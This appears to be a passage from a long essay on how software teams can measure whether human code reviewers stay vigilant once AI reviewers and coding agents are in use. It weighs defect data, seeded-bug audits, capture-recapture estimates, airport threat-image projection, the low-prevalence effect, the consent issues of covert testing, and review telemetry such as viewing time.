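The most alarming figure in the Faros report is a 242.7% rise in incidents per pull request, but monthly incidents rose by only 57.9%. If both figures described the same teams, their pull requests must have fallen by more than half, yet Faros reports that the average developer merged 16% more of them. The two figures probably come from different teams, or a few teams with unusual ratios may have raised the average.

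In the Faros data, writing and reviewing changed together. The number of pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3%, and AI agents had begun to review about a quarter of pull requests. The data therefore can't establish Faros's conclusion that the problem lies in how code is written and not in how people review it.

The best evidence on agents' code comes from *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026). Xia and Miller tracked each line that people and coding agents added to 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026, and recorded whether and why it was later changed or removed. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines. After adjustment for project and file type, the rate of all corrections combined was 49% higher for agents' lines, with a plausible range from 5% to 112%.

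Reverts did not differ significantly, but the estimate was so imprecise that agents' lines could have been reverted at anywhere from about half to 3.5 times the human rate. A team that relied on reverts could therefore miss a real difference in bugs. For the same reason, the flat reverts at the company that doubled its output are weak reassurance.

Xia and Miller also looked at the share of pull requests that each project merged without review. For every additional ten percentage points, later changes to agents' lines were about 6% more frequent relative to human lines. This is only weak evidence that review prevents bugs, because the measure includes every later change, such as new features and tidying, and projects that skip review may differ in many other ways. The researchers also could not observe how good the reviews were.

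*From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) examined open-source projects before and after they adopted AI and found no reliable change in bug fixes, reported bugs or failures of automated tests. Bug fixes rose by 13.3% immediately after adoption, but this could be due to chance. Averages over whole projects may hide a problem with agents' code if agents wrote only a small part of each project.

Other researchers have used static analysis, in which a program checks code for suspicious patterns without running it. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, 2026) found that 22.7% of the issues introduced by AI-written changes were still in the latest version of the project. Such issues aren't necessarily bugs, and *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) treats similar warnings only as signs of risk.

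*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared functions by human developers with functions that three AI models wrote from the same descriptions. The models produced fewer defective samples in Python but many more in Java, and more security vulnerabilities in both. Nobody had reviewed the models' code, so these differences come entirely from how the code was written. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) covered 126 studies. A team can learn from this literature which mistakes to expect from a coding agent, but not whether the team's reviewers will notice them.

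### Authoring, volume or review

Most of these results have more than one possible cause:

| Result | Could authoring explain it? | Could volume explain it? | Could weaker review explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More duplicated code (GitClear) | Yes | Not directly, as it is a share of changes | Yes, if reviewers stopped objecting to it |
| More bugs per developer (Faros) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More bugs per pull request (Faros) | Yes | Yes, because pull requests grew | Yes |
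| More bug fixes to agents' lines than to human lines (Xia and Miller) | Yes | Only if agents' changes were harder to review because of their size or number | Yes, if people checked agents' code less closely |
| More vulnerabilities in unreviewed AI code (Cotroneo and colleagues) | Yes | No | No |

Escaped defects can increase simply because developers merge more changes. At Spotify, the number of changes merged each month more than doubled as AI sped up development, and the company reviewed its quality controls in response, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). If each change is as likely as before to contain an escaped defect, doubling the number of changes will double the number of escaped defects, even if reviewers are as vigilant as before.

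Chance variation is a further problem when measuring a single team. DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering Q2 Report* found that many organisations' change failure rates now swing by three percentage points in either direction, against an industry benchmark of 4%. A team with 100 deployments a quarter and a true rate of 4% would record a rate at least three points above or below that in about one in five quarters by chance alone.

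People expect AI to have smaller effects than that. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026) describes a 2026 DORA report that models a rise in the change failure rate from 5% to 6% after adoption. A team would need about 8,000 deployments before adopting AI and 8,000 afterwards to have a good chance of detecting such a rise.

### A retrospective on each escaped defect

A team can learn more from its escaped defects by investigating each one. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for companies that use AI to develop AI. For each piece of AI-generated work, the company would record whether and how a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, what defects the work had, how severe they were and when someone found them.

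To learn about vigilance, a software team should also record what the AI reviewer commented on and whether a careful reader could have seen the bug. Together, these details narrow down the cause:

| AI reviewer | Human reviewer | Could a careful reader have seen it? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged the bug | Dismissed the comment | Yes | Too little trust in the AI, perhaps after many false alarms |
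| Missed the bug | Approved the change | Yes | A lapse of attention or a lack of skill |
| Missed the bug | Approved the change | No | The bug needed a test, or knowledge that the reviewer didn't have |
| Missed the bug | Never looked | Either | The team's decision to skip human review |

Only the second row points to a loss of vigilance, and even there the team needs an unassisted test to separate attention from skill.

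Almost any bug looks obvious once someone has pointed it out, so it is hard to judge whether a careful reader could have seen it. The team could mix the original change with some correct ones, give them all to three or four colleagues who don't know about the bug, and count the bug as visible if most of them find it.

The type of bug that escapes can also help show whether vigilance has declined. Paul and colleagues compared security defects that escaped review in Chromium OS with ones that reviewers caught. Reviewers had caught all 53 uses of functions known to be dangerous, which are visible in a line or two of code. They had caught only 9 of 81 failures to check input properly, and 3 of 65 cases where code used a resource after releasing it. The study drew the caught defects from review comments and the missed ones from a bug tracker, so these aren't true detection rates. But the contrast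 is large and predates AI review, so a team whose escaped defects are mostly input-checking failures would have little reason to blame AI review.

Paul and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that reviewers with more reviewing experience were more likely to miss a security defect. So reviewers, including senior engineers, were missing bugs that look easy before AI code review. *Which bugs are missed in code reviews* (2022) covers 187 bugs reported after the code was merged in 28 projects. About half were errors in what the code did, and more than a third of those concerned the handling of exceptions (unexpected errors while a program runs).

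A rise in the share of escaped defects that were visible would suggest a decline in vigilance. Suppose that in the first two rows of the earlier example, multiplied by ten to avoid fractions, half of the defects are visible to a careful reader and half are not. Careful humans catch 80% of the visible defects that reach them and 20% of the others, while careless humans catch 10% of both kinds. The AI catches 80% of the visible defects and 60% of the others.

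| | Defects introduced | Visible defects that escape | Other defects that escape | Visible share of escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI, careful humans | 200 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| With AI, careful humans | 300 | 6 | 48 | 11% |
| With AI, careless humans | 300 | 27 | 54 | 33% |

The AI removes a larger share of visible bugs than of other bugs, so visible bugs should make up a smaller share of escapes if people stay as careful as before. A rise in that share would be a warning even if total escapes fell, as they do here from 100 to 81. But the team would need many escapes to be confident. Even with these totals, a change from 20% to 33% is only just larger than chance would often produce.

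The team also needs data on changes that led to no escaped defects. If an AI reviews 80% of all changes, about 80% of escaped defects would come from AI-reviewed changes even if AI review had no effect on how many defects escape.

Retrospectives have limits that better record-keeping won't remove. Chan and colleagues point out that they depend on tests and monitoring to reveal defects, and that tests and monitoring may catch human mistakes better than AI ones. Bodkin and colleagues object that retrospectives don't establish how many defects are too many, and that they are a lagging indicator. By the time a team has traced enough escaped defects to see a pattern, its reviewers may have been skimming for months.

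A team can shorten the wait by looking for escaped defects itself instead of leaving users to find them. *An Industrial Experience Report on Retro-inspection* (2022) describes seven rounds of later inspection covering about 2.5 million lines of code, in which inspectors found 527 major defects, 1,683 moderate ones and 1,082 minor ones. A team could re-read a random sample of its merged changes in the same way, which would also reveal bugs that nobody had reported. But the inspectors found only about one major defect in every 4,700 lines. At that rate, a team that re-read 50,000 lines would find about ten, too few to reveal anything but a very large decline in vigilance.

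## How would a seeded-bug audit work?

In a seeded-bug audit, the team hides a known defect in a pull request, sends the request for review as usual and records whether the reviewer objects. This is faster than re-reading merged code to find what reviewers missed, because the team already knows where the bugs are. If the AI reviewer misses all the planted bugs, the share that people catch is the residual detection rate. The developers who started from GPT-4's reviews were also looking at planted issues, but they knew they were in an experiment, whereas an audit tests people during ordinary work.

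Software engineers have planted bugs in programs since the 1970s, mostly to estimate how many real ones the programs contained. Airports add fake weapons to X-ray images to measure how well screeners spot them, which is closer to what a software team needs.

### Mills's estimate of the bugs nobody has found

Harlan Mills described the method in a 1972 report for IBM. According to *Software Quality*, an article for programmers, one member of a test team inserts a known number of faults and the others find as many faults as they can. Suppose they find 15 of 20 seeded bugs, along with 45 real ones. If real bugs are as easy to find as seeded ones, the testers have found three-quarters of both:

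real bugs in total ≈ 45 × 20 ÷ 15 = 60

About 15 real bugs then remain. Mills wanted this estimate, but an audit of reviewers needs only the detection rate for seeded bugs, which is 15 out of 20.

Both uses depend on the seeds being as hard to find as real bugs. If the 45 real bugs were only half of the total, the program would have contained 90, and the estimate of 60 would be 30 too low. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) cites an objection by John Musa and co-authors that seeded bugs are much easier to find than natural ones. In an audit, easy seeds would make reviewers look more vigilant than they are.

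Teams also forgot to remove the seeds, or introduced new errors when removing them. McConnell (1997), in *Gauging Software Readiness With Defect Tracking*, therefore recommends seeds of one or two added lines, which are safe to delete. That rule excludes missing checks, one of the kinds of bug that reviewers most need to notice. A review audit can include missing checks as long as nobody merges the faulty version.

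### Why capture-recapture fails when people see the AI's comments

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, applies the same reasoning to two people who debug a program without any contact. In its example, the first person finds 20 bugs and the second finds 25. If five of these are the same, the second person has found a quarter of the first person's bugs, and so presumably a quarter of all bugs:

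total bugs ≈ 20 × 25 ÷ 5 = 100

This estimate doesn't require seeded bugs, but a small change in the number of bugs in common changes it a lot. It would be 83 with six in common and 125 with four.

*Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) dates the method's first use in software inspections to 1992. Briand and colleagues tested several versions of it on requirements documents that NASA staff had inspected and whose defects were already known. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and estimates of the number of defects could be far too low. A pull request usually has one or two reviewers and only a few bugs, so the estimates would be even less accurate.

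A team might hope to use the AI as one inspector and the human as the other, adding up their findings over hundreds of pull requests. The calculation requires the human to be no more likely to find a bug because the AI found it. Showing the human the AI's comments breaks that assumption. In these invented examples, the code always contains 100 bugs and the AI finds 60:

| | Human reports | Both report | Estimated total |
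|---|---|---|---|
| Human can't see the AI's comments | 50 | 30 | 100 |
| Human sees the comments and endorses most of them | 58 | 54 | 64 |
| Human sees the comments and rarely repeats them | 6 | 2 | 180 |

In the second row, the human adds only four bugs to those the AI found. Together they have found 64 bugs, which equals the estimated total, so the review looks complete even though 36 bugs remain. The less the human searches beyond the AI's comments, the more complete the review looks. In the third row, the human finds the same four new bugs but doesn't repeat what the AI has already reported, and the estimate nearly triples.

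Hiding the AI's comments until the human has finished would make their reviews more independent, but not fully, because both tend to find the easy bugs. In the earlier example with 60 easy bugs and 40 hard ones, the AI caught 70, the unaided developer caught 50, and about 41 would have been the same bugs. The formula would then give a total of 85 bugs instead of 100. Seeding avoids this problem because the team knows how many bugs it planted.

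### Fake weapons in airport X-rays

Airport screeners rarely see a real bomb, so many airports use threat image projection. The system adds a stored image of a weapon or bomb to the X-rays of between 1% and 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was a projection. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image.

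In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, to find out how many projections it takes to distinguish good screeners from poor ones. At first, about 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. At that level, 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people and the rest is chance. For decisions that affect someone's job, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took between 159 and 324 projections per screener, depending on the half-year.

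Given these figures, an audit can measure a team or a group of teams, but it can't score individual developers. Someone who reviews five pull requests a week, with seeds in 3% of them, would need almost 13 years to receive 100 seeds.

The scores predicted how screeners performed against real objects. The airport also sent people through security with hidden weapons and dummy bombs in almost 1,200 covert tests. A screener whose projection score was one standard deviation above average had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the object. But screeners caught a larger share of the projections than of the real objects, partly because some projections look artificial. A team's seeded detection rate will probably also overstate the share of real bugs its reviewers catch, so changes in the rate are more reliable than the rate itself.

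The airport's average score rose over the four years until many screeners were near the maximum. They may have improved or begun to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its image library each year, which was apparently too little to keep the test difficult. Developers would recognise a repeated bug much sooner because they discuss their code with each other.

Most of these systems can't measure false alarms properly, because a screener who stops a bag with no projection may have found a forbidden bottle of water. Some systems instead insert a stored image of a complete bag, with or without a weapon. Software teams can likewise hide a bug in a current pull request or replay an old one whose faults they know. Replays are easier to score and suit the unassisted test, but reviewers would soon notice old code in their daily queue, so a team auditing everyday attention has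 to alter current changes.

### Choosing the seeds

The best source of seeds is the team's own record of real defects, which the team can search with the method Yang and colleagues used to build CRBugBench. They collected review comments that led to a fix before merge. They also collected later fixes linked to a bug report and used the SZZ method to trace them to the pull requests that had introduced the bugs. A language model then checked links between fixes and pull requests and rejected more than a third, often because the earlier change had only reformatted or moved the faulty line. When the researchers checked 40 of the final bugs by hand, 37 were real defects that a reviewer could have detected. They recommend that teams build a similar collection from their own code.

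A team can plant an old mistake in a new place. It can't just replant the original bug, because the surrounding code has changed and somebody may remember it. For example, if an old pull request left out a currency conversion for discounted orders, the seed could leave out the conversion in a new change to shipping charges. Two experienced developers who haven't been told about the bug should try to find it. The organisers should drop any seed that neither can find even with plenty of time, because missing it wouldn't show that a reviewer lacked vigilance. They should also use the same proportions of each bug type in every audit.

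Next, the team runs its AI reviewer on each candidate and keeps the ones it misses. AI reviewers give different answers on different runs, so a single miss isn't enough. Somebody also has to read the AI's comments. In one experiment in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, a function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known values. In all five runs, the AI raised a different concern, about the order of the data, and declared the function correct. A script that counted any comment on the function as a catch would have discarded this seed. Seeds like this are among the most useful, because a person who reads the AI's plausible comment may think the function was properly checked.

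If the AI catches 70% of candidates, the team needs more than three candidates for each seed it keeps. The baseline has to come from unaided reviewers working on the same seeds. If the AI reviewer is upgraded, the bugs that the new version misses may be harder than those the old version missed, and reviewers would then seem to have become less vigilant. The team can make the periods before and after the upgrade comparable by using only seeds that both versions miss.

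### Planting the seeds and keeping them out of the product

The organisers ask authors in advance for permission to alter some of their pull requests. A program then randomly chooses which pull requests to alter and which bugs to seed, so the organisers can't favour quiet afternoons or particular reviewers. For each chosen request, the organisers prepare a copy with the bug and set the original aside. The reviewer gets the copy through the normal queue, along with any comments from the AI reviewer.

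Some of the selected requests should go through the same preparation but receive no bug. These clean controls show how often reviewers object to sound code. They also prevent reviewers from recognizing seeded requests by a side effect of the preparation, such as an unusual delay before the request reaches them.

If the reviewer asks whether the code handles a discounted order, and that is the seeded bug, the author has to either reveal the seed or lie to a colleague. The simplest rule is to count any question that points at the bug as a detection and end the test there. Planting seeds in a coding agent's pull requests avoids putting a colleague in this position, but a team that did only this would learn nothing about how people review code written by people. The share of seeds planted in agents' code should stay the same from one period to the next, or a change in who wrote the code could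 be mistaken for a change in vigilance.

The team must prevent seeded copies from merging, even after approval, with a repository rule that neither the author nor the reviewer can override. The same rule can briefly delay every approved request, so that the block doesn't reveal which one is seeded. Two people should hold the list of seeds, in case one is ill when something goes wrong. Nobody should plant a security hole in a public repository, where an attacker or another project could copy the code before the team removes it.

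Once the reviewer has decided, the organisers withdraw the copy and send the original to a different person for a genuine review.

### Recording the result and telling the reviewer

Two judges who don't know which period a review comes from should compare the reviewer's comments with a description of the bug:

| What the reviewer did | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Described the bug, or what it would do, before approving | Caught |
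| Commented on the faulty lines but named a different problem | Noticed but not diagnosed |
| Approved the change without mentioning the bug | Missed |
| Approved the change without opening the file | Missed without reading |
| Claimed that a clean control had a bug | Possible false alarm |

The last row needs a further check because a clean control may contain a real bug that its author overlooked. If the live AI reviewer flags a seeded bug, that result doesn't count towards the residual detection rate, but it still shows whether the person acted on a correct comment.

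Language models could do much of this judging. In CRBugBench, the majority verdicts of three models agreed almost perfectly with the researchers' verdicts on 40 reviews. A team would still need to check for the same agreement on comments written by people, which are often as brief as "what about refunds?"

With both hits and false alarms, the team can calculate sensitivity and the cut-off, as for Ana and Ben.

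Reviewers who catch a seeded bug should learn immediately that it was planted. Otherwise they would think less of the author and might spend an hour explaining the bug. Reviewers who miss one can be told privately at the end of the round, a few weeks later, because telling them sooner would alert them to the audit and change how they read the next pull request. They can then say whether they skipped the file or read the faulty line and saw nothing wrong. But people don't remember one review among dozens well, so the unassisted test is better evidence of skill.

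### Could a program write the seeds?

Collecting hundreds of realistic bugs by hand takes a lot of work. A program can make thousands of artificial ones, called mutants, for example by changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" or deleting a line. Engineers use mutants to evaluate automated tests. If a mutant changes what the program does and no test fails, the tests don't check for that change.

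*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) compared mutants with 357 real faults from five open-source programs. Test sets that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, regardless of how much of the code they ran. For 73% of the real faults, the tests that exposed the fault also exposed some ordinary mutant. The others included wrong choices of algorithm, which small changes to single lines don't imitate.

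Google shows mutants to developers on a very large scale during code review, as examples of faults that the current tests would miss. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues studied about 1,500 real bugs at Google in *Does Mutation Testing Improve Testing Practices?* (2021). For around 70% of them, mutation testing of the change that introduced the bug would have produced a closely related mutant, and a test written to catch that mutant would probably have caught the bug.

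This is good evidence that mutants can stand in for real faults when automated tests do the checking, but it has little bearing on human reviewers. A test fails whenever the result is wrong, regardless of how the code looks. A reversed comparison in otherwise careful code may be obvious to a human reader or almost invisible, depending on the names around it. Google's mutants are also labeled, so no one there has to find them.

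Bugs that people invent aren't reliable substitutes either. Musa thought them too easy, whereas Andrews (2005) found that hand-seeded faults seemed harder for tests to detect than real ones, and that mutants were about as hard as real ones. Both may be right about the seeds they had in mind, since difficulty depends on who invents the bug and what that person considers a hard bug. Real past defects at least began as someone's mistakes. A team that wants to use mutants could mix some in with adapted real defects and see whether unaided reviewers catch the same share of each. If they do, the team can add more mutants of those types.

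### How many seeds are enough?

Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 20 seeds. Their estimated detection rate is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 39% to 78%. With 50 seeds and the same rate, it would still run from about 46% to 72%. The estimate is uncertain even when every defect is caught. Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, gave an AI auditor 12 faulty packages of code and specifications and a clean version of each. It found all 12 defects and accepted all the clean versions, but the interval for its detection rate extends down to 75.8%.

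Comparing two periods takes many more seeds, because both estimates are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 45%, at the usual 5% significance level, a team needs about 173 seeds in each period. If the AI catches 70% of candidates, the team would have to prepare nearly 580 candidates for the first period alone.

The figure of 173 assumes that every result is independent. Results from the same reviewer aren't, because a careful person tends to catch several seeds and a careless one to miss several. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation that comes from differences between people. If it is 0.1 and each reviewer gets five seeds, the requirement grows by 40%:

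173 × (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1) ≈ 242

That is about 48 reviewers with five seeds each. The larger number is a conservative estimate if the same people take part in both periods, because lasting differences between them mostly cancel out. Results from the same seed are also correlated, so showing ten bugs to 17 people each provides much less information than showing 170 different bugs once each.

Ten developers who each review five pull requests a week review 650 in a quarter. Planting 173 seeds in that time would mean putting one in more than one in four pull requests, which would disrupt the team's work and soon become obvious. At a rate of 2%, the team would get 13 seeds a quarter, so collecting 50 might take a year. A small team can therefore detect only a large fall in the share of seeds caught. With 50 seeds in each period, that share would have to fall from 60% to about 32% for the team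 to have the same chance of noticing. The company that doubled its output averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month, so it could plant 173 seeds at a rate of 2% within two months. Small teams would do better to pool their results with others that use the same AI reviewer, or to use the unassisted test, in which every pull request can contain a known bug.

### Audits make bugs commoner

People searching images miss more targets when targets are rare, as do people on a long watch. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in simulated baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Radiologists and professional baggage screeners also show this "low-prevalence effect".

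An audit reverses part of this effect by making bugs more common. In the earlier example, 1.5% of pull requests reach the human with a serious defect that the AI missed. Seeding bugs in another 2% more than doubles that share. If reviewers respond as the volunteers did, the audit will make them more vigilant, and the team will overestimate how vigilant they were without it.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested almost exactly this. Students searched images for rare target letters among similar letters. The researchers mixed in extra "probe" images that always contained a target, and showed students where it was after each one. In one experiment, probes raised the detection of targets in ordinary images from 68% to 76% without increasing false alarms. Eye-tracking showed that students looked at no more letters than before,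 but looked first at those resembling the target they had seen most often in probes.

When people searched for both a T and an O, and all the probes contained the same letter, they got no better at finding the other one. Similarly, a team whose seeded bugs were mostly missing checks might see its detection rate rise while its reviewers remained just as likely to overlook a race condition. Reviewers could be most likely to miss the rarest kinds of bug. In a phone game about airport security, players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of bags but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

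Researchers disagree about why people miss more targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people become much more reluctant to report a target, with no consistent change in their ability to tell targets from other things. The smaller studies reported larger shifts, so publication bias may have exaggerated the average. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes the misses mainly to lapses of attention. Becker and colleagues found that probes improved people's ability to find targets without making them readier to report one. But in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) told people that they had added images with targets, which raised the share with a target to 44%.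 In their more realistic experiment, people caught more simulated tumours than under the usual system of two readers, but also raised more false alarms. An audit could similarly make reviewers object more to everything, which is another reason to include clean controls.

All of these experiments involved searching pictures, which takes seconds. Code review takes longer and depends more on reasoning, so rarity could have a much weaker effect there, or a stronger one.

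A large team can measure how much the audit itself raises vigilance. It could randomly assign half of its reviewers to receive seeded bugs in 1% of their pull requests and the other half in 4%. If the second group catches a clearly larger share of them, the audit is raising vigilance, and the first group's rate is closer to what it would be without an audit. Smaller teams can at least keep the seeding rate constant. Their detection rate will then be somewhat too high in every period, but a fall between periods will still suggest that reviewers have become less vigilant.

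Some managers may welcome the distortion and keep the audit running to make people look harder. Few alternatives have worked in the laboratory. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to counter people's tendency to miss rare targets, including making them respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only bursts of images with frequent targets and feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms.

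### Consent and trust

In 2020, two researchers at the University of Minnesota covertly tested how the volunteers who maintain the Linux kernel review code, without asking anyone's permission. Under false names, they submitted what they called "hypocrite commits", small patches that seemed to fix one problem but introduced a worse one. They planned to warn the maintainers before any faulty patch could be merged, and none was merged. In April 2021, after the same research group sent more faulty patches, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman stopped accepting contributions from the whole university. Developers then re-examined more than 400 of its earlier changes and found that most were fine. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper.

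Their precaution against merging resembles the one in the protocol above, but it did not protect the maintainers' trust. The maintainers objected to having their time used without consent, and afterwards could not tell which other contributions were sincere. An employer that planted bugs in secret could expect its developers to become similarly suspicious of every odd-looking pull request.

Companies have more experience covertly testing their staff with fake phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password. The results suggest that catching people out may teach them little. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Employees offered training after falling for a fake email did not become harder to fool, and may have become easier. Ho and colleagues (2025), in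 *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent ten such emails to over 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system. Trained employees had a failure rate only 1.7% lower than untrained ones.

The choice of email mattered far more in the hospital study, where between 2% and 31% of people fell for it. A company that used an easy email in spring and a hard one in autumn would have recorded a sharp rise in people fooled, even if its staff were just as vigilant. Seeded bugs could vary just as much in difficulty, so a team should show the same pool of bugs to different reviewers in each period, or use results from unaided reviewers to balance the difficulty.

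Some tests also cause lasting resentment. In December 2020, the web company GoDaddy tested its staff with a fake email promising a $650 holiday bonus, and later apologised. The equivalent in code review would be a seeded bug that exploited a reviewer's trust in a close colleague, or one that arrived during an outage, when people have to approve fixes quickly.

A seeded-bug audit doesn't need that kind of deception. Airport screeners know that some of the weapons they see are projections, and their scores still predict how well they find real ones. A team can explain the audit beforehand, including how often seeds will appear and who will see the results, and keep secret only which pull requests contain seeds. Reviewers should be able to decline, but if the busiest or least confident ones all do, the detection rate will describe only those who remain. Announcing the audit a month or two before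 the first seed gives reviewers time to stop looking for seeds.

Managers should receive only the team's overall rate. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, but they have hundreds of results for each person. A developer would have results for only a handful of seeds, so a low score would mostly reflect bad luck. Punishing a developer for it would also give everyone else a reason to flag anything that might be a seed.

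## Which everyday review records indicate attention?

A seeded-bug audit can take a year to collect enough results, but review systems automatically record every approval, comment and delay. Most of these records are poor evidence of attention. The most useful is how long a reviewer has each changed file on screen, because a reviewer who never opens a file can't find bugs in it. Screen time doesn't show whether the reviewer understood the code, so a team also has to ask reviewers about the code.

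### Waiting time is not reading time

"Review time" can refer to several measures. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) lists review delay (from the request to the first feedback), review duration (from the request to the decision) and review speed (lines reviewed per hour). Delay and duration can be almost entirely waiting time.

Suppose Dan and Ella each receive a 100-line change at 9:00. Dan opens it at 13:00, scrolls through it for two minutes and approves it. Ella opens it at 9:10, reads for 50 minutes and asks about a missing check. Dan went through the code at 3,000 lines an hour and Ella at 120. A team that calculated speed from the time they received the change would get about 25 lines an hour for Dan and 100 for Ella.

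This mistake is easy to make because researchers often have only elapsed time to work with. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023), which describes experiments at Meta, notes that most studies measure the time from a pull request's publication until someone merges or abandons it.

Queues, time zones, meetings and reminders all affect how long a request waits. Meta (2022) found that chat messages to the most likely reviewers of slow changes cut average waiting time by 7%. This helped the code's authors, but there is no reason to think that anyone read more carefully. Osmani reports that in the Faros data, median review duration rose by 441.5% and time to first review roughly doubled, while more pull requests merged without review. The longer durations probably don't reflect greater care.

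*Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* compared code review measures with bugs reported after release in Google Chrome and Qt, a toolkit for building applications. The measures included the time from upload to approval and the number of "rushed" reviews, meaning those faster than 200 lines an hour. Neither had a consistent relationship with bugs from one release to the next. For one release of Qt, a statistical model explained 62% of the variation in defects with the review measures and 61% without them. Past defects were a much more consistent predictor. Code review may still have prevented many bugs in these projects, even though these measures could not show where.

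### Time with the code on screen

Meta also logs "Eyeball Time", the total time reviewers spend looking at a change. It started doing this while trying to speed up reviews, because it expected Eyeball Time to fall if reviewers responded by rubber-stamping changes. It did not report whether reviewers with less Eyeball Time miss more bugs.

Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) came closest to testing this in *First Come First Served*. They gave 106 developers a change with five files, and planted one bug in the first file and another in the last. Half of the developers saw those two files in the opposite order. The software recorded which files were on screen, and developers spent less time viewing the last file than the first.

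One bug denied a discount to customers at a particular membership level. The odds of finding it were 64% lower when its file came last. The other bug, a missing instruction that made the program apply two shipping rates instead of one, was about as easy to find in either position. Less viewing time was therefore associated with missing the discount bug but not the shipping bug. The researchers varied the order of the files, not the viewing time, so tiredness or the effort of remembering earlier files could also explain the result.

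Viewing time varies for reasons other than how carefully someone reviews. Large code changes take longer to read, and checking AI comments adds time. Experienced reviewers may need less time. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of the research, cites eye-tracking work in which experts found more errors than novices with less visual effort. The logged time can also be wrong, because a reviewer may leave a page open over lunch or read the code in a separate editor.

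A team can reduce these problems by pausing the viewing timer after a minute without scrolling or typing, and by comparing reviewers only with their own past reviews of similar-sized changes. It can also count the changed files that never appeared on the reviewer's screen. If the team uses an AI reviewer, it can measure viewing time separately for files with and without AI comments. If viewing time falls only for files without comments, reviewers may be treating the lack of comments as a sign that the code is safe.

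### Comments, approvals and runs of approvals

Counting comments per line is easy, but the count is misleading unless it separates people from bots. Suppose that in January a team's reviewers write 30 comments on 20 pull requests. In June, a new AI reviewer writes 40 comments on another 20 pull requests, and people write 20. The total has doubled from 30 to 60, although people are writing a third fewer comments. Agarwal and colleagues warn of this problem, which began with older bots that reported test results or suggested updates.

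Fregnan and colleagues excluded known bots and accounts with "bot" in their names, which removes much of the noise. This filter won't remove comments that a developer copied from an AI or that an agent posted through a developer's account. Counting replies can also mislead, because a person who answers five AI comments has written five comments without necessarily reading anything else.

Even the number of human comments on a file varies with its place in the list, which review tools usually sort alphabetically. In 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects, Fregnan and colleagues found that files shown later received fewer comments. The study of Qt and Chrome, which left out bot comments, found no direct link between the amount of discussion and later bugs. However, changes without discussion tended to occur in parts of the program that had many past defects, and those parts went on to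 have more. If a team finds that its bugs follow reviews without discussion, the reason may only be that those reviews covered defect-prone parts of its program.

Approval rates have risen among people who review agents' code, but better code can raise them just as reduced attention can. They also depend on who counts as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues report that for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, only the developer who started the agent examined the code, compared with 21.5% for human pull requests. Agents' code seems to get more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer doesn't.

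A long run of approvals without comment may not indicate rubber-stamping, because such approvals are common enough for long runs to occur by chance. Voss, a software blogger, cites a 2024 study of five large projects in which reviewers approved 64.7% of pull requests without a comment. At that rate, a reviewer has about a one-in-three chance of a run of ten or more silent approvals in 100 reviews, even if each review is independent of the last. If better code raises the approval rate without comment to 80%, the chance of such a run rises to over 80%. Nobody appears to have tested whether bugs are more common at the end of a long run than at the start.

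Code that changes after approval is a more useful warning sign. Voss reports that this happened more often when the approval had no comments. Unless someone looks again, no human has reviewed the later changes, however careful the original review was.

### Confidence and gaze

Reviewers who miss a defect are often as confident as those who find it, so self-rated confidence is a weak indicator of missed defects. People also describe their own attention inaccurately. In the eye-tracking experiment by Khojah and colleagues, 20 of the 32 participants said an AI label did not change how they reviewed code, but even they tended to give the label or the code under it some extra attention.

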